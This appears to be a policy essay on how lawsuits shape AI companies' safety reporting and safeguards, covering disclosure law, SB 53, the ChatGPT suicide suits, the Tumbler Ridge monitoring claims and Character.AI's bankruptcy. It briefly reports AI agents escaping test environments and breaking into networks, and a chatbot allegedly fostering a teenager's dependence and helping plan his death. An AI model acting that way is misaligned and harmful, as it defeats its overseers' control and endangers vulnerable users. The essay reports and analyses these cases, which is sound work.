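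Congress had already tried to protect such forecasts with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. The safe harbor covers a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson compared forecasts by 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the Act. Afterwards, more companies issued forecasts, and they issued more of them. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the technology boom of the late 1990s.

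Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) used a better design in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*. They studied derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made these suits harder to file by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before suing. Because the states passed their laws in different years, the researchers could compare companies already covered by a law with companies not yet covered. The covered companies issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary reports and wrote longer discussions of their results.

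Other researchers have found the opposite. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, examined three legal changes that raised or lowered the threat of class actions. Companies issued more forecasts when the threat rose and fewer when it fell. Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?*, found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits and some evidence that it deters certain kinds. One explanation is that damages in a securities suit usually depend on how many people bought shares at an inflated price, so a company can limit them by announcing bad news early.

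Taken together, the studies make it likely that some suits silence some companies. They don't establish that litigation reduces disclosure in general.

### How far the comparison holds

Earnings forecasts and system cards both contain uncertain judgements by people inside a company, which a lawyer may later present, with hindsight, as lies or admissions.

But a shareholder sues over a company's statement, while a person harmed by an AI system sues over the harm and uses the statement only as evidence. A company can therefore avoid many securities suits by saying nothing about its prospects, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is usually not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule. A developer that says nothing about its agents can still be sued when they break into a hospital's network. Because silence protects AI companies less, litigation should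 affect their safety reports less than it affects forecasts. Bonta's deception claims are the exception because, like a shareholder's claims, they concern statements.

Forecasts and incident reports also have different readers. Investors pay more for shares in informative companies, and they find out within months whether a forecast was right. Nobody pays a developer directly for a frank account of an escaped agent, and readers usually can't check it. So developers may give up safety disclosure more easily than companies give up forecasts, even if the legal threat is smaller.

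The research also mostly measures how much companies say. After a suit, a developer might keep publishing system cards of the same length but replace a specific description of an escape with a general warning about "unexpected behaviour". Counting documents would not reveal the change. Safe harbors that reward warnings, such as the one in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, may encourage this boilerplate.

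The analogy becomes partly literal when AI companies sell shares to the public, because federal law makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement for a stock offering. The warning about uninsurable catastrophes that the nonprofits quote against Anthropic comes from a registration statement. The threat of one kind of lawsuit gave the company a reason to be candid, and other plaintiffs then used what it had disclosed.

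### Ways to protect candid reports

American law already protects some safety improvements from this problem. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because people would otherwise hesitate to make them. OpenAI's tighter internet restrictions after July are the kind of measure this rule is meant to encourage. But many courts do not extend the rule to a report explaining what went wrong, so a company may face less legal risk if it fixes a flaw quietly than if it also publishes the reasons.

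Aviation has the best-known alternative. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, which pilots distrusted because the same agency could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

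NASA staff remove identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The program excludes accidents and crimes. A similar program for AI could cover an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, but it would exclude a successful break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

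A second rule applies to crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, and a federal statute bars anyone from using its report in a civil action for damages over the accident. In its regulations, the Board interprets this ban as covering its conclusions about the cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. A widow suing an airline can therefore use the measurements and maintenance records, but has to pay her own expert to explain what they mean. METR did a similar job at OpenAI, but it needed the company's permission, and no statute limits the use of its findings. An identical statute would not have stopped Bonta from using them, because he is not suing for damages.

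Hospitals have broader protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets them report errors voluntarily to outside organisations that collect and analyse the reports. The reports and the resulting analysis are privileged in most court proceedings, but a patient's original medical records are not. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59 percent of general hospitals treating Medicare patients worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those thought it valuable. These figures don't show how many patients the scheme has saved.

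Some lawyers have asked courts to create a general "self-critical analysis" privilege for companies that investigate themselves. A federal trial court in Washington accepted the idea for hospital staff reviews in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), but most judges since have been reluctant to recognize it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor sought the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. The Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that companies rarely stop routine safety reviews just because a plaintiff might read the minutes. It added that any such privilege would cover only documents that a company had kept confidential. The privilege could therefore protect a developer's internal review but never a published system card, and if anything would make publishing riskier by comparison.

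Proposals for AI borrow from several of these models. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommend combining mandatory reports of serious incidents with voluntary reports and reports from the public. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go much further by tying protection from liability to publishing safety reports.

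### Compulsory reports and SB 53

A legislature can also make reporting mandatory. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report certain dangerous incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026). They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

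When reporting is compulsory, a lawyer who advises a company to withhold a report is advising it to break the law, and the missing report could be better evidence for a plaintiff than the report itself. Competitors must report too, so being candid no longer makes a company an easier target than its rivals. SB 53 reduces the risk a little by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not bar plaintiffs from using them in court.

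The suit's effect on candid reporting depends on which incidents the law requires developers to report. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents' conduct qualified. OpenAI said in August that the rules should go beyond reporting. Bonta brought his main claims under older laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

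Legal requirements can also make companies' documents vaguer. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a specific promise creates a legal duty that a vague one does not. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on when a promised safeguard applied, and a cautious company might respond by promising less. Legislators could prevent this by specifying what a framework must contain, or by having outsiders check it.

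State lawsuits may also lead to more disclosure. Vinyas notes that some of the other states suing OpenAI have asked judges to order it to disclose incidents. If one of them wins such an order, the litigation will add to what the public knows, whatever its effect on voluntary system cards.

### What victims could lose

Laws that protect candid reports can also hide evidence from the people a company has hurt. In 2004, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of hospital mistakes. When Jean Charles sued a Jacksonville hospital over his sister's severe neurological injury, the hospital withheld incident reports, claiming that the federal Patient Safety Act protected them. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2017. It held that records a hospital had to keep under state law did not become privileged when the hospital also placed them in its patient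 safety system.

An AI developer could try the same manoeuvre by sending its only account of an incident through a confidential channel. Victims would probably lose more than they do in medicine, because a patient at least knows which hospital treated her. A company whose network an agent has entered may not know that the intruder was an AI system, let alone whose it was. Bonta learned from OpenAI of more than 50 incidents beyond those it had made public. Some may have affected nobody outside the company, but the owners of any other systems involved would need to know about the incidents before they could repair the damage or sue.

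The Safety Board's distinction between facts and conclusions would meet much of this objection. A developer could be required to tell the affected party and the state what its agents did and when, and to preserve the logs, while its engineers' opinions about the cause could not be used in damages suits. Plaintiffs would still lose the engineers' explanation, which is often the best evidence of negligence. The distinction would also be hard to apply to AI agents, since a statement that an agent was "trying to find the answers" is partly fact and partly interpretation. A victim would need the logs to challenge that interpretation.

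## The chatbot death suits and defensive safety measures

Families who sue over a death usually blame the chatbot's behaviour, which the company can change long before a court rules. OpenAI and Character.AI both changed how their chatbots behave soon after the first families sued them, and this is the best evidence so far that lawsuits make AI products safer. But some of the changes may be defensive safety practices, which a company adopts mainly to reduce its legal risk, whether or not they reduce harm.

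### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. The parents allege that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made Adam dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

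OpenAI referred PolitiFact to a statement that the suit had quoted "selective portions" of the conversations. In its formal answer, the company argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to contact a crisis line or someone he trusted. The parents later added a claim that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before his death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Their main example was that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss suicide, but later instructed them to stay in the conversation.

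The Raines want damages and an injunction. In *For All Issues So Triable*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball quotes the eight measures they ask for. These include age verification for every user, parental consent and controls for minors, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. ChatGPT would also have to automatically end any conversation that turned to methods of suicide.

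Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated about a dozen cases from around California, which means one judge handles the evidence and legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that the objection came from the Raines' side. The order also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of eight of the cases. Five concern deaths, three of them of adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

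Judges have so far ruled mostly on procedure. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). One of those lawyers counts 19 coordinated suits (Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). A separate federal suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that suit in favour of the state cases, and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" (Courthouse News). No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused any of the deaths. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", which would take it outside product liability if judges agreed (National Law Review,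 *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026).

One order did have an immediate effect. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, which it said was when it first learned of the situation. Within about a week of the suit, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

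### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight suits share lawyers and much of their text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, safeguards that are easy to get around, and a broken pledge to spend more of the company's computing power on safety research. They also say that OpenAI made the chatbot flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

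State consumer protection suits avoid the families' hardest problem, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state usually has to show only that the company misled the public. New Mexico used the same strategy against Meta and won $942 million in two stages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the new group is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and that seven of the eight are Republicans. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry.

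### What the companies changed

By the time the eight states sued, OpenAI and Character.AI had both made several rounds of changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Legal events shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-ups with a suicide hotline, stricter filters for minors, a notice after an hour of use | Megan Garcia sued over her son's death that week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
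| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity summaries for parents | Both suits were pending |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, and reasoning models for conversations with users in distress | The Raines had sued in August |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A default model retrained to recognise distress, delusion and emotional dependence | The Raines' suit was pending |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for users under 18, and age checks | Several suits were pending |
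| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Seven more suits had followed in November |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, on by default for users it identifies as minors | Florida had sued in June |

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off voice and image tools. Parents can't read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may send the parent an alert. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and a rule that the chatbot should not use romantic language with minors or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI has also begun publishing results from tests of how its models treat minors.

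These changes cover about half of the Raines' demands. OpenAI estimates users' ages instead of verifying everyone's, and offers parental controls without requiring a parent's consent. It tells parents about some crises, but only if they have linked their accounts. The company has not announced that it will end conversations automatically or accept quarterly audits, the two demands that would most limit its control.

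### Did the suits cause the changes?

Character.AI announced its first safety measures within a day of Garcia's suit and its model for teenagers within days of the Texas suit. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It also promised parental controls, which it released a month later. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner.

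A separate model for teenagers takes more than three days to build, so some of this work must have begun earlier. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the work was "already" underway. Companies have a reason to say so, but the claim is plausible here because OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that spring after users complained.

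Other pressures grew in the autumn of 2025. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, it cited regulators' questions and news reports. However, the suits partly caused these pressures. Garcia and the Raines testified in the Senate that September, and journalists took much of their reporting on the deaths from the families' complaints.

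Meanwhile, customers were pushing OpenAI the other way. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which by OpenAI's own measure gave at least 25 percent fewer bad answers in mental health emergencies. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Customers who are attached to a chatbot won't ask the company to discourage that attachment, so market pressure would probably not have produced the same changes.

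Events in Canada show that a lawsuit isn't always necessary to prompt defensive safety measures. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa and threatened to legislate, The Logic reports. Two days later OpenAI promised to strengthen its rules on referring users to the police. It also said it had already loosened them "several months ago", according to Global News. The first family to sue, that of a girl wounded in the attack, did so in March.

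The suits probably brought the protections for teenagers forward by months and made the alerts to parents more extensive. The suits deserve less credit for the better behaviour of newer models, which OpenAI was already training. Even a few months matter when so many users are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning (ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025)).

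### Which changes reduce harm

Retraining the model has the best evidence. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that 91 percent of the new model's answers in difficult conversations about suicide met its standards, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises* reports a 65 percent improvement in conversations suggesting psychosis or mania, and an 80 percent drop in bad responses to emotional dependence. But OpenAI chose the test conversations and set the standards. It also measured what the model wrote, and nobody has published evidence on whether fewer users harmed themselves.

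OpenAI later tested short safety summaries, which carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Testers had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries in everyday conversations, so this safeguard seems to have little downside for ordinary users. It also addresses the weakness in long conversations that the Raines' complaint exposed.

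Scripted hotline messages are weak evidence of care. A pop-up with a telephone number costs almost nothing, and a defence lawyer can cite how often it appeared. If OpenAI's figure is right, ChatGPT suggested more than a hundred times that Adam Raine seek help. Companies have good reason to show a hotline number once, because it may help somebody who hasn't thought of calling, but repeating it mostly creates a record for the company's defence.

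The Raines' demand for automatic termination of conversations could make things worse for some users. It would prevent the chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but it would also cut off a person in crisis, perhaps in the middle of the night. Psychologists used to worry that talking about suicide encourages it. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies in which people were asked about suicidal thoughts, and none found a significant increase in those thoughts. The participants were talking to humans, usually trained ones, rather than chatbots. Still, a company that thinks only about its liability will prefer to end the conversation, because any further reply could be quoted in court.

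Refusals and restrictions also affect people who aren't in danger. After OpenAI started sending sensitive messages to a more cautious model, some users accused it of treating adults like children, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. Altman conceded in October 2025 that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company would relax them, which he thought it could do safely because it now had better tools for recognising distress. This reversal came two months after the Raines sued, which suggests that OpenAI was not thinking mainly about juries.

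Age checks protect teenagers but also gather sensitive data. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), an adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teenage version can verify their age to leave it, which can mean submitting a selfie or an identity document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that age prediction has limits. Age prediction also does nothing for adults, who account for three of the five deaths in the Volokh Conspiracy's breakdown, so a focus on minors fits the legal pressure from juries and attorneys general better than it fits the pattern of deaths.

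Character.AI's exclusion of minors from open-ended chat is harder to judge. It reduces the company's legal risk and may have protected many children from unhealthy attachments. But some minors will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot with fewer safeguards, and nobody has measured how many.

Safety staff who work on protecting distressed users can't also work on stopping models from helping people build weapons. A developer that responds to lawsuits will move staff toward harms that produce plaintiffs every month. I have found no figures showing that this has happened at any company, and such a shift might be overdue. Ball observes that AI companies have better methods for measuring whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should deal with a troubled teenager. A reader replied that caring about one risk doesn't preclude caring about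 the other, though that is less true of a company that doesn't hire more people.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors have faced the threat of lawsuits for much longer than AI developers, and researchers have measured how doctors respond. They practice defensive medicine when they give or withhold care mainly to avoid being sued, for example by ordering an unnecessary scan or avoiding risky patients and procedures. Repeating a hotline message to chatbot users resembles ordering the scan, and banning teenage users resembles avoiding risky patients.

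*Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed doctors in six high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania. Of the 824 who responded, 93 percent said they practised defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43 percent had ordered clinically unnecessary imaging. Forty-two percent of all respondents had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complex problems. The doctors were reporting their own behaviour during a malpractice insurance crisis, when they had a political reason to exaggerate.

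Kessler and McClellan avoided that problem in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) by examining what doctors did. They studied elderly Medicare patients hospitalised with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, and compared states that had limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, with states that had not. Hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 percent where the reforms directly reduced liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. So the extra care prompted by the threat of lawsuits was expensive and did little for patients.

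In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied active-duty service members, whom the law for decades barred from suing over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their families could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and the service members themselves could sue civilian hospitals. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, which let the researchers separate the effect of immunity from that of the patients' condition. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from suit reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

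Lawsuits have more room to improve safety at AI companies than in medicine. Doctors already take great care because of licensing, long training and professional standards, so lawsuits add only a little. ChatGPT had no parental controls before September 2025, and a product's first safeguards usually prevent more harm than later ones. Somebody else also usually pays a doctor for an extra scan, while an AI company pays for its own safeguards and loses customers who dislike them. AI companies should therefore be less tempted than doctors to add expensive precautions and more tempted to add cheap, visible ones. As they add safeguards, their situation will become more like that of doctors, and further suits may achieve less.

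### The monitoring dilemma

The claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting rest on a safety measure OpenAI took. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that automated software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police but found no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and told nobody. The attacker opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting.

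After that family sued in British Columbia, seven more suits followed in California on 29 April 2026. The families allege that a safety team concluded the user posed a specific threat and urged the company to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders overruled the team. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) describes an internal debate in less damning terms. In September the province also sued in California, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

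If OpenAI had never scanned the conversations, the families could not have made this claim. They would have had to argue that the company should have scanned them, which is harder, as the Florida State University case shows. OpenAI's defence there is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A lawyer comparing the two cases might conclude that a company is legally safer if it doesn't scan conversations.

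*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the 1995 ruling against an online service that moderated its message boards, created the same incentive. Four years earlier, in *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a federal court had treated a service that didn't review its content like a bookshop, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of a libel. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and let board leaders delete messages, so Justice Stuart Ain held it responsible even for posts that nobody at the company had read. He expected customers to pay enough extra for a moderated service to offset the legal risk, and therefore dismissed the objection that services would stop moderating.

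Congress passed Section 230 before it was clear whether he was right. The law's protection went beyond the problem it was meant to fix, because courts came to read it as covering services that ignored complaints as well as services that moderated imperfectly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for false posts about a man even after he had reported them. The judges reasoned that if notice created liability, services would delete whatever anybody complained about. That concern was reasonable, but the ruling also left services with no legal reason to read complaints.

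The Tumbler Ridge claims are narrower than the one in *Prodigy*. The families say that OpenAI's staff read these particular messages and made the wrong decision, not that the company is responsible for every conversation because it monitors some of them. California already has a similar rule for psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

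That rule may have backfired. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) compared states that adopted such duties at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5 percent. Edwards's explanation is that patients stop confiding in therapists, or therapists avoid dangerous patients. This is only one study, and the effect is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy. But chatbot users who fear being reported to the police could similarly move to an open-weight model on a home computer, where no company can see the conversation.

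So far OpenAI has not reduced its monitoring. The day before the seven California suits, it published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes automated detection, trained reviewers and referral to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's new criteria allow a referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under them. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Canada's AI minister said the company would also recheck old cases, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Ending the monitoring would also be risky, since a jury could consider a company careless if it ignored what its rivals watch for.

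The greater danger at present is that companies report too many users to the police. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Suppose that one in a million, or 900 people, is planning an attack, and that software catches 810 of them but also flags one innocent user in 10,000. That is about 90,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If reviewers keep all the real cases and dismiss 99 percent of the innocent ones, the police receive 810 real reports and 900 false ones. If fear of lawsuits leads reviewers to dismiss only 90 percent, the police receive about 9,000 false reports and no more real ones. Each false report may send armed officers to the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager, and takes police time away from real cases.

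Users have begun to sue over monitoring too. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who say that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside contractors review millions of conversations. OpenAI therefore faces claims that it reads too many chats and that it does too little about what it reads. Experts who spoke to BetaKit after the shooting urged caution about a new reporting law for this reason (BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

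It isn't clear whether reports have increased. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months. These figures don't include referrals that OpenAI made on its own initiative, which would be a better measure.

Congress solved a related problem by requiring online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about to a national clearinghouse, without requiring them to search for it. The law also limits their liability for reporting. Services search anyway, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Violent intentions are much harder to identify than illegal images, which software can often match against known copies. A similar law could still protect a company that monitors and reports in good faith, while leaving it liable if it ignores a threat that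 its own reviewers judged to be serious. The Tumbler Ridge families could sue under such a law if they could prove their allegations about the safety team.

### Juries and safety policy

Ball objects that the injunction the Raines seek "amounts to public policy", because audits and age verification would affect hundreds of millions of people who have no voice in the case. He has long criticised American tort law and still thinks it could "squash" the AI industry if nobody restrains it. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* objects that juries might impose liability for behaviour that only "a tiny fraction of the audience" engages in.

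Juries in these suits see a distorted sample of a chatbot's users. They hear about one teenager who died, but not about the users the same chatbot talked out of suicide or those who would lose something if it became more cautious. Jurors in medical cases have the same difficulty, which is one reason doctors order unnecessary scans. Claims against OpenAI are now pending in nine state courts as well as in the California proceeding, so juries may also make incompatible demands of the company.

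But juries would not write the policy. The Raines ask for their injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's supreme court held in 2020 that judges, not juries, decide claims under that statute. A jury can award damages for a death, but the company then decides what to change. A manufacturer that can prevent a harm cheaply is not excused from doing so because the harm is rare. If legislators think a verdict has set the wrong standard, they can replace that standard.

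Ball still wants the courts involved. He calls *Raine* "the tort system working as designed", and points out that the main danger in the case, a chatbot's excessive agreeableness, appears nowhere in the EU's AI Act, Colorado's 2024 law or the California bills of the time. Legislators were trying to imagine future harms, while courts hear about harms that have already happened. He proposes that legislators give judges a common framework for applying tort law to AI, and that specialists write technical standards for how a model should treat children and people in distress. A company could then show that it had met a standard chosen for its effect on users, and would have less reason to count hotline messages.

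## Character.AI's bankruptcy, the cost of litigation and relocation

Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, two years after Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. If lawsuits can bankrupt a developer, they can change who builds AI and where, and they may leave a dangerous product with a less careful owner.

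### How far the lawsuits caused the failure

The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under a judge's supervision. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had settled with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases, but others kept suing. In January 2026 Kentucky brought what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot harm case by a state. Pennsylvania sued in May over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

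The company's accounts suggest that it would have failed even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny reports figures from a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total revenue, including advertising, had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would have covered little more than half of those two costs, before any legal fees. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

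Character.AI's troubles began before the first suit over a death. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google licensed the company's technology and hired back both founders along with part of the research team.

The suits probably did more damage when the company looked for a buyer or new investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more, but Character.AI couldn't. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo 2026) describes a declaration by the company's investment banker, Adam Dunayer. An earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors from August 2025 and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". Dunayer's account of this feedback was secondhand, and he was trying to persuade the judge to allow a short auction. Some of the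 28 may also have mentioned the lawsuits because it was more polite than mentioning the company's losses.

The auction is some evidence that fear of inheriting the lawsuits had deterred buyers. A buyer in bankruptcy can usually leave old claims behind, and under those terms the company attracted competing bids for its app. A contract signed in November priced the app at $10 million, and the winning bid in December was worth more than $32 million. That is still a small fraction of the company's earlier $1 billion valuation, so fear of lawsuits can't explain most of the lost value. The suits seem to have prevented a rescue and hastened a failure that was already likely.

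### The app, the chats and the victims' claims

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and hired most of its staff. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 18 employees remained, six of them on the safety team, and that the company expected only eight of the 18 to stay through the case. The clearest loss of safety in the episode was the departure of so many staff while the app stayed open to more than 20 million monthly users.

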